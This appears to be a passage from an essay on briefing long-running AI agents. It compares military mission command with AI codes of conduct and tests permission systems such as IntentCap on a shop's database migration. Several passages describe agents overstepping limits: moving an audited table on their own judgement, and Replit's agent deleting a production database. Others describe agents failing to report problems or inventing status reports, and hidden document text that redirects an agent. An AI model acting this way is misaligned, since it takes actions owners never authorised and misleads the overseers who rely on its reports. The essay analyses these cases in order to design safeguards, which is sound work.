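The U.S. Army and Microsoft seem to settle hard cases in opposite ways. A U.S. Army subordinate who is unsure whether to wait for the commander should act rather than wait, within the commander's intent. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that a model following the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Microsoft published in September, will fail in its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Microsoft is not yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

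The Army's rule is about whether there is time to ask, and Microsoft's is about what to do when only a violation would get the job done, so an agent could follow both. For example, if an update removed the command for emptying the database, the agent could look for another permitted way to empty it without waking the owner.

The rules conflict when the limit has gone stale. An officer who found the accountants' signed report, and could not reach the owner in time, might move the orders table and tell the owner afterwards. A model following Microsoft's draft would probably leave the table alone and miss the deadline. The draft ranks the code first, then the policies of the company deploying the model, then the user's preferences. By default, files, web pages and tool outputs have no authority, so the signed report might be good evidence that the audit is over, but it could not give the agent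 permission to touch the table. This is frustrating when the report is genuine, but it stops anyone from getting the table moved by planting a fake one.

Much of the difference comes from how much harm waiting would do. Suppose that leaving the orders table until morning would cost the shop £200, while wrongly moving it would cost £20,000. The agent should then act alone only if it is more than about 99 per cent sure that the owner would approve. A military company that would lose as much by waiting as by acting wrongly needs to be only slightly more than 50 per cent sure. Staff in *Multinational Experiment 3* judged their commander's wishes with about 70 per cent accuracy. An agent that judged the owner's wishes equally well should leave the orders table until morning, although the same accuracy would be enough for the company to act.

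An agent can also do harm by stopping partway through a task. If it halts after emptying the new database and before refilling it, the shop may have nothing to run on. Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude models should behave, gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about rather than stop halfway through.

The January 2026 version of the constitution is meant to avoid both kinds of mistake. Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long job, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make its choices reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. When something blocks the work, such as a refused permission,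 Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a safeguard does not apply, and would much rather Claude report that it cannot do the task than get round the safeguard. This guidance would apply to the agent that moved the orders table during the audit.

OpenAI takes a more contractual approach in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models. The late 2025 version required an agent working on its own to keep to a scope agreed with the user, which covered the sub-goals it could pursue, the side effects it could cause and when it had to pause. Every scope also needed a time limit or another condition after which the agent would stop unless the user authorised it again. Microsoft's draft has a similar stopping condition.

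This is close to the expiry date that B Company's order lacked at Mill Bridge, though it limits how long the agent may act rather than how long it should trust the purpose. It also works better for databases than for battles, because a company facing an imminent attack cannot stop work at midnight when its authority runs out.

### Would an agent qualify for mission command?

Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, thinks the armed forces should treat agents as subordinates, placing them under human commanders, certifying them on real missions and expecting them to act on intent when they lose contact. Officers are used to setting limits on a mission in advance, such as when to abort and how much risk to accept, and Nichols wants agents to work under the same kind of orders. He proposes year-long pilots in which ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, command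 a unit otherwise made up of agents. The pilots would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not involve lethal force.

His experience comes from running agents at home as a hobby since 2023. He now has dozens, which look for underpriced computer hardware within his intent even when he is unreachable. He admits that running agents in a basement is different from fighting a battle, and that nobody audits him. If his agents misread him, he loses his own money, so this is a fairly forgiving test of the idea.

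The Army's conditions for mission command are stricter, and agents meet some of them better than others. The Army wants competent subordinates whose abilities their commanders continually assess. Agents are highly competent at many tasks, but unevenly so. In Nichols's example, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, then failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A colonel can safely assume that a captain who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, but nobody can make that kind of assumption about an agent. Nichols therefore wants to certify agents task by task. But when an instruction goes stale, the agent faces a situation that nobody planned for, which its certification may not cover.

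Trust is a bigger problem. The Army says that there are few shortcuts to it, because people build it through shared experience, and that commanders give more authority to subordinates who have proved themselves. An agent remembers earlier jobs only if somebody has saved a record of them, and the developer may replace the model within months, so a user's confidence may rest largely on an earlier model's work. The Army's preference for action was also partly meant to counter timidity in officers, who may hesitate for fear of a reprimand. An agent has no career to protect, and one that tends to overreach needs a preference for restraint instead.

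Agents are better placed when it comes to shared training. The Army says that even hastily assembled units can work together if they have learned the same doctrine. Training on an enormous amount of human writing gives models at least some of the cultural and professional expectations behind an instruction. Published codes of conduct could also become a kind of doctrine that users and agents share. But an agent still lacks the personal part of implicit intent, such as its owner's preference for missing a deadline over annoying the accountants.

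Accountability is hard to apply to agents. Under American doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates answer to them for how they use that authority. Nichols accepts that only half of this carries over, because commanders can pass tasks down to an agent, but it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He therefore wants the officer who deploys the agents to take responsibility for the whole risk and to keep a record of every order, every task that agents give each other and every human intervention.

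Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, doubts that this is enough. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector would set its own sub-goals, reorder them whenever a new radar track appeared, and decide when to consult a person. Even if its instructions said when to consult, the agent would have to interpret them. Its memory of earlier operations could also change how it read the order. The force might then strike one target rather than another for reasons that neither the commander's intent nor the developer's could explain.

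A human staff also breaks an order into parts and decides what to refer upwards, so some of this applies to any large headquarters. But an inquiry can question staff officers and hold them responsible. Davidovic also argues that people could not supervise the agents in real time without using more agents, which would also have to interpret the intent. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and concerns agents that fuse intelligence or manage battles in lethal operations. Nichols's pilots would stay out of lethal operations too, so the two disagree less than they first appear to. In the shop's case, it is still reasonable to hold the owner responsible for a move they ordered, though they may not have known that the agent would search the old backups.

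Honest reporting matters as much as any of this, because commanders cannot update their orders to address problems they don't hear about. Agents have a mixed record of reporting problems. Claude Code pointed out nearly every conflict that Xu and Wu planted between an instruction file and the code, but the agents that Mehtiyev and colleagues tested left the stale lines uncorrected. If the shop's agent cannot find one country's customer file and doesn't report it, the owner will switch to the new database on Friday believing it includes every customer.

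The Ukrainian officers who concealed lost positions were afraid of being ordered to retake them. An agent would omit information for some other reason, but its owner would be just as badly informed.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Copies of one model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, so a phrase that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. Nichols observes that a flaw in a model can affect a thousand copies, unlike one soldier's bad day. Anthropic similarly warns in its constitution that copies of Claude make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

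Suppose the owner has ten shops, each with its own copy of the agent, and each copy has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the purpose on any given move. The owner should expect an average of one misreading per move, whether or not the errors are related. But all ten copies will go wrong together only about once in ten billion moves if their errors are independent, compared with about once in ten if they always err together. In the second case, no copy makes a mistake on the other moves, so the owner gets no warning.

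This also limits how much one copy can check another. If each misreads the purpose with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both misread it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 10 per cent, the chance that both copies err is 1 per cent if their errors are independent, 5.5 per cent if *ρ* is one half, and 10 per cent if they always err together. In the last case the second copy is useless as a check on intent, though people may find its agreement very reassuring.

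The true correlation is probably well below one, because copies have different records of their work and most systems add some randomness to what a model writes. People can share a misreading too, as the three Australian commanders apparently did. Identical subordinates also have advantages. They can predict one another, and an owner who finds a flaw in one copy knows to retest them all.

### Can a model judge what its user wanted?

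Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model cannot do this reliably on its own. Users write imprecise requests and leave out some of the facts that would settle a doubtful case, which even a better model could not supply. In one experiment they cite, by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents that could ask questions succeeded up to 74 per cent more often than agents that could not. A second model that judges whether an action fits the user's intent does not solve the problem, because it lacks the same information and an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

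As of April, none of the 21 commercial agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined relied on a model to validate actions against the user's intent. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open, and 15 asked for approval of individual actions. Wang and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment in favour of human control, but the evidence is weaker than that because a company may choose an approval button for reasons other than safety, such as being able to say later that the user approved the action.

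An agent can request approval dozens of times during a single programming job, and people come to approve the requests without reading them, much as they click through browser warnings. Choosing "always allow" to stop the interruptions gives the agent broader permissions, and nothing later narrows them. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work. Without that access, the agent could not have deleted the database, however it interpreted its purpose.

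One safeguard is to separate an agent's purpose from its permissions. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system called IntentCap that does this. Before an agent does anything with an outside effect, a model proposes a short-lived permit, or lease, for that action. An ordinary program then checks the lease against fixed rules. Because the program is not a language model, no argument about what the owner would really want can change its answer.

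Each part of a lease must come from the proper source. Only the user can supply the goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations and the approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, the tool's description supplies the form of the command, and anything the agent reads along the way counts only as data. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two documents and post a notice in a named code repository. If hidden text in one document names a different repository, the program refuses the lease because that name does not appear in the user's request.

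Let *U* stand for everything the user has authorised and *N* for everything the agent thinks the purpose requires. An agent that reads purpose as permission does whatever is in *N*. Under IntentCap it may do only what is in both,

*U* ∩ *N*.

Knowing the purpose can therefore narrow the agent's powers, because the agent needs no lease for anything outside *N*, but can never widen them beyond *U*. Misreading the purpose changes *N* but not *U*.

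If the owner had authorised work only on the customer records and the new database, IntentCap should stop the agent from moving the orders table, however urgent Friday seemed. It should also stop the agent from restoring erased customers, because the owner never listed the old backup. A sub-agent receives narrower powers than the agent that created it, so the one that never received the ban would still be unable to delete the orders table. Compaction should not remove the limit, because the checking program does not depend on the agent's memory.

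In preliminary tests, IntentCap approved none of the unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four sources into one trusted source, IntentCap approved 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94 per cent. But they replayed events from existing benchmarks, and have not yet measured how well IntentCap protects a working agent from start to finish, how much it slows the agent down, or whether attackers could adapt to it.

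The system also gives up part of disciplined initiative, because the agent can still choose its method within *U* but cannot decide that a limit has gone stale. When the owner writes at eleven on Wednesday that the orders table should move too, the new message can widen *U* at once. If the owner is asleep and the agent has only the accountants' signed report, it cannot move the table. Wang and colleagues point out that users cannot foresee every permission a long job will need, so a strict *U* may bring back the stream of requests that people approve without reading.

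A permit can also allow too much. The owner authorised the agent to empty the new database, so a lease to do so would pass the check even after a colleague had stored gift-card balances there. An agent that knew the database was supposed to hold only trial data could request a narrower lease, so it is worth stating the purpose even where a program enforces the limits. But if the owner decides in a meeting to keep the old database and tells nobody, the agent will keep requesting leases for the move and the program will keep approving them, because Tuesday's request still authorises it.

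## What should a brief for a long-running agent contain?

Suppose the online shop had planned its move for a weekend, when fewer people are buying. At six on Friday evening the owner gives the agent these steps and goes home:

> Move our customer records to the new database this weekend. Make a trial copy first. Then empty the new database, copy everything again and switch the shop over to it. Do not touch last year's orders.

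An intent-based brief for the same job might read like this:

> **Why:** The company that hosts our old database will shut it down at noon on Monday, and the shop cannot take orders without its customer records. **End state:** Every current customer can log in and order through the new database. The old one is intact, so that we can switch back. **Planned steps:** Make a trial copy. Empty the new database, which should hold nothing except that copy. Copy everything again and switch the shop over. **Priorities:** Keeping our data safe matters more than meeting the deadline, and the deadline matters more than tidy records. **Avoid:** Even if the move succeeds, it is unacceptable to email customers about it or restore records that we erased at a customer's request. **Limits:** Work only in the two databases. Do not touch last year's orders, which the accountants are auditing until Sunday night.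 Only I can lift these limits. **Questions and reports:** Stop and ask me before you delete anything you did not create, or if you cannot reach the end state within the limits. Meanwhile, carry on with work that does not depend on my answer. When you report, list what you changed and anything in this brief that turned out to be wrong. **Expiry:** This brief lapses at eight on Sunday evening unless I renew it. If it lapses, change nothing and wait for me.

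The brief still includes the steps because they are probably right, and the agent shouldn't have to invent a plan when the owner already has one. Calling them "planned" lets the agent replace them if they fail.

The parts of the brief place different duties on the agent. Miller's *Delegation Architectures*, based on work on military drones first presented in 2003, describes five ways to delegate to automation. A supervisor can give a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, or a policy that ranks possible outcomes. A machine given a goal may use any available means, while one given a plan must follow it "regardless of outcome". Either must report if it can't comply. By these definitions, the first brief obliges the agent to empty the new database whatever it finds there.

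Miller thought policies suited orders that must cover unforeseeable circumstances. In one system, commanders scored requests for radio bandwidth in advance. A request for weather information might score 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if a reconnaissance task needed it from a particular satellite for a particular division. The owner's list of priorities is a cruder policy. Miller's scheme has no separate place for the reason behind a goal, so a machine that follows it perfectly may keep pursuing a goal that has become pointless.

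The scheme was still a proof of concept and had not been rigorously tested with human operators. Miller cites experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which a similar interface improved performance when people supervised several robots in a game. These results support flexible delegation, but they don't show what happens when the goal or policy goes out of date.

### When the weekend does not go to plan

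On Friday night the new database rejects any customer record without a phone number, and 400 customers have none, so the task can't be done as written. An agent with only the steps might leave those customers out or invent numbers for them. The second brief requires that every current customer be able to log in, so the agent can't leave them out. Tidy records are the lowest priority in that brief, so the agent can make the phone number optional and mention the change in its report.

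Or the agent might finish early, at three on Saturday morning. If it has only the steps, it stops there, but if it also knows the end state, it has a reason to test some logins and discovers that nobody can get in because the two databases store passwords differently.

The third kind of staleness arises if a colleague stores gift-card balances in the new database after the trial copy. The second brief covers this case because it specifies what the database should hold and requires the agent to ask before deleting anyone else's data. But under either brief, the balances are lost if the agent empties the database with a single command without first checking what is in it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests telling the model to check, before running any command that deletes or restarts something, that the evidence supports that specific action.

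The second brief works worst when the purpose changes. At noon on Saturday the hosting company rings the owner and offers another year at half price. The owner accepts, no longer wants to move, and forgets about the agent. The agent switches the shop over that night, because the expiry time comes almost a day too late to stop it. The first brief might have done less harm, because an agent with only the steps could have got stuck on the phone numbers. The owner can switch back, because the end state required the old database to stay intact, but somebody will have to copy across the records of customers who have joined since.

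### How good is the evidence for each part?

Much of the second brief rests on analogy with armies or on the advice of people who build agents.

| Part of the brief | Best support | Tested on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developers' advice, and Anthropic's experiments in training models on reasons | Partly: adding a reason made one model obey a rule more often and another less |
| End state | Army doctrine | No |
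| Priorities | Winner and colleagues found that stated values produced more agreement than preferred actions when a mission changed | No, only on people |
| Anti-goals | Staff distant from a commander in the organisation were worse at rejecting false statements about his intent | No, and only indirectly on people |
| Hard limits | A separate program refused every unsafe action in a set of replayed events | Yes, but only where a program enforces the limit |
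| Stopping and reporting | Agents that could ask questions succeeded more often | Yes |
| Expiry | OpenAI and Microsoft both want agents to have stopping conditions | No |

Developers have recommended for some time that instructions include reasons. Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices*, a guide to an earlier generation of models, contrasts a bare ban on ellipses with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. Anthropic argued that the model can generalise from the explanation. The model can also use the explanation to recognise when the ban is out of date, because avoiding ellipses serves no purpose once people read the answers on a screen.

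Anthropic suggests that a brief for Claude Fable 5 state what the larger task is, whom it is for and what the result will enable them to do. It says the model "tends to perform better" when given these reasons but provides no figures. Tsuchida and colleagues found mixed results, so an owner who plans to reuse a brief should test it with and without them on the model that will do the work.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details the user leaves out while carefully controlling side effects. In the Model Spec itself, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask questions where appropriate. The second brief leaves the agent with fewer assumptions to make.

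Anthropic found that telling the model to check each claim of progress against a tool's output nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Instructions about when to pause are harder to get right. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* recommends telling an unattended agent that the user isn't watching, so that it doesn't pause for permission it already has. Anthropic warns that this wording can also make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request, so the owner should follow it with a list of occasions that do require a pause.

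### Length and vagueness

The second brief is about six times as long as the first. Anthropic's *Best practices*, written for users of its coding agent, warns that performance degrades as the context window fills, but a few hundred tokens take up very little of a window that holds hundreds of thousands.

A more serious cost is that every added line can conflict with another or go stale. Suppose each sentence has an independent 2 per cent chance of going stale over the weekend. The first brief has four sentences, so the chance that at least one goes stale is

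1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8 per cent.

The second has sixteen, which raises it to about 28 per cent. The sentence about Monday's shutdown may be safer than the steps, but the telephone call shows that it isn't immune.

Much of what people write in briefs may also be useless. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of its coding agent's system prompt for the newest models, with no measurable loss in coding tests. Those tests may not have included tasks where circumstances changed after the instructions were written, so the result is weak evidence about whether a brief should state its purpose. Anthropic also found that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive and can make a newer model's work worse, so an instruction can go stale because the agent has improved.

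The owner can safely cut anything the agent could find out for itself, such as the names of the tables, but should keep facts that exist mainly in the owner's head, like the shutdown and the audit.

A purpose can also be too vague to help. If the owner had written "We want our customer data in good shape", the agent could justify merging duplicate accounts or deleting old ones. Anthropic's *A Field Guide to Claude Fable* says that the model follows overly specific instructions even when a change of course would be better, and that when instructions are vague it falls back on industry practice that may not suit the job. The U.S. Army likewise wants mission orders to give enough direction without being so detailed that they stifle initiative. One way to test a purpose is to name something tempting that it rules out. "Good shape" rules out almost nothing, but the owner's real purpose rules out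 switching to a database that can't take customer orders.

### A backbrief before the work starts

The agent may misread even a good brief, and a misreading does the least damage if someone catches it on Friday evening. The backbriefs in Shattuck and Woods's study rarely covered anything beyond the plan, but Ulysses S. Grant and William T. Sherman did better in April 1864.

Grant's letter of 4 April described the whole spring campaign as well as Sherman's part in it. Nathaniel Banks was to attack Mobile, Benjamin Butler was to move on Richmond from the south side of the James River, and Grant would go with the army facing Robert E. Lee. Sherman's reply of 10 April, printed in *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman*, repeated the aim of breaking up Joseph E. Johnston's army and added that Johnston must be kept too busy to send troops against Grant or Banks. On that point, Grant had written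 only that all parts of the army should work together. Sherman had inferred the rest, perhaps with help from their earlier conversations, and putting it in writing gave Grant a chance to correct it.

Sherman also explained what he would do if Johnston upset the plan. If Johnston fell back behind the Coosa River, one of Sherman's armies would push for Rome, Georgia. If Johnston fell back behind the Chattahoochee, that army would join another of Sherman's. A cavalry division that met a stronger force on a raid could take refuge at Pensacola, and Sherman looked no further ahead than these contingencies.

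On 19 April Grant replied that the Confederates might also abandon one front and concentrate their whole strength on the other. If Johnston seemed to be leaving to join Lee, Sherman was to follow as hard as he could. The officer who carried the letter could stay a day to fill in gaps. Sherman's revised plan of 24 April covered what his forces would do if Johnston tried to leave, and how the army he was sending round the flank could retreat if Johnston turned on it. The campaign began on 5 May.

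Even in this exchange, Grant did not rank the two aims he gave Sherman, which were to break up the enemy's army and to damage the enemy's resources. The aims conflicted that autumn, because Sherman wanted to march to the sea and leave the Confederate army to a subordinate. Grant asked whether Sherman shouldn't destroy that army first, then agreed to the march. They could settle the matter by telegraph, but an agent can't consult an owner who is asleep. The two generals' later accounts of the original objectives also differed. Grant named both Johnston's army and Atlanta in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, while Sherman insisted that Atlanta was not an objective.

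The shop's owner could ask the agent to restate the purpose, describe its plan, and say what it would do if a step failed, it finished early, or it found evidence that the move no longer made sense. Suppose the agent answers that it will close the shop from midnight to six so that no new customer signs up during copying. The owner, who has advertised a sale starting at midnight, can add a line to the brief.

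Nobody seems to have measured how many misunderstandings such an exchange would catch. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a smaller version, in which the system shows the user how it has classified the task and lets them correct it. The paper tests whether the kind of task helps predict which chatbot's answer people will prefer and how hard a request is, but it does not test the exchange itself.

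### Keeping the brief current

For long jobs, Anthropic recommends that the agent check its work at regular intervals, using separate sub-agents to compare it with the specification. This should catch a badly copied table but not a change of purpose, because the specification itself is stale. The sub-agents would approve the switch to a database the owner no longer wants. The agent has to ask the owner whether the purpose has changed.

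How often it should ask depends on the cost of asking. Suppose each message costs *k* in the owner's time, the purpose changes at a rate of *λ* per hour, and each hour of unwanted work costs *h*. If the agent asks every *T* hours, it will on average work for half that time before it learns of a change. As long as changes are rare, the total cost per hour is about

*k*/*T* + *λhT*/2,

which is lowest when

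*T* = √(2*k*/*λh*).

If a message costs £10, an hour of unwanted work costs £40, and the purpose changes once every 200 hours, the agent should ask the owner roughly every ten hours whether it has changed. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the owner answers promptly.

A regular timer also spaces check-ins as if every hour of work could do equal harm, when in this case most of the harm comes from one action, the switch. A message just before the switch would have given the owner a chance to mention Saturday's telephone call, and the agent could have gone on testing the copy while it waited. For a job with one or two consequential steps, a checkpoint before each of them is probably more useful than a regular timer.

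Compaction may delete the brief before any of this happens. Anthropic provides wording for developers who write their own summary instructions. The summary should state every limit and decision exactly and stay close to the user's words, but condense the model's reasoning much further. It is safer to keep the brief in a file and have the scaffold reload it word for word after each compaction. Repeating the restriction helped in the experiment with the deleted emails, though it didn't prevent every deletion.

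Reloading can also bring a stale instruction back. If the accountants finish on Saturday and the owner lifts the ban on last year's orders, a scaffold that reloads Friday's brief will restore the ban, so the owner's changes have to go into the file as well as the conversation.

Sub-agents need the brief too. A sub-agent that checks phone numbers can do without most of the planned steps, but the lead agent should copy the purpose, limits and expiry time exactly, because a ban is likely to get lost in a paraphrase. The lead agent must also tell its sub-agents when the owner changes something, and stop them when the brief expires. This advice follows from how agents lose instructions, but nobody appears to have tested all of it together.

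Tomašev and colleagues propose a much larger system for the same problem. Before delegating a task, an agent would make sure that the result can be checked precisely, and if it can't, the agent would divide the task further. "Copy every customer record" meets this requirement, since a program can compare the two databases, but "make the new site pleasant to use" does not. The agreement between the agents would also specify the sub-agent's role, its resources and how often it reports. As with IntentCap, each sub-agent would receive only the permissions its part of the work requires.

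The delegating agent would then watch for events that call for a new plan, such as a failed check or an outside service going down. It could automatically hand failed work to another agent if the work were reversible, but would have to stop or call a person if it were irreversible and important. In a long chain of delegation, an agent would either accept full liability for everything the agents below it did or halt until the human renewed its authority. The second option resembles the expiry time in the shop's brief, except that a further delegation would trigger it instead of a set time.

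Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments on any of this, and parts of their design, such as agents bidding for work under automated contracts, would be excessive for one shop's weekend. They recognise that checks add overhead, and would let short, low-risk tasks bypass the system.

Their list of events that should prompt a new plan includes a change of objective and cancellation of the task. The system learns of either only if the delegator reports it. If the owner accepts the hosting company's offer and forgets to mention it, the sub-agents will keep their permissions and their work will pass every check. The owner could reduce this risk by naming in the brief a colleague who is likely to hear of a change of plan, so that the agent can ask them before it switches the shop over.
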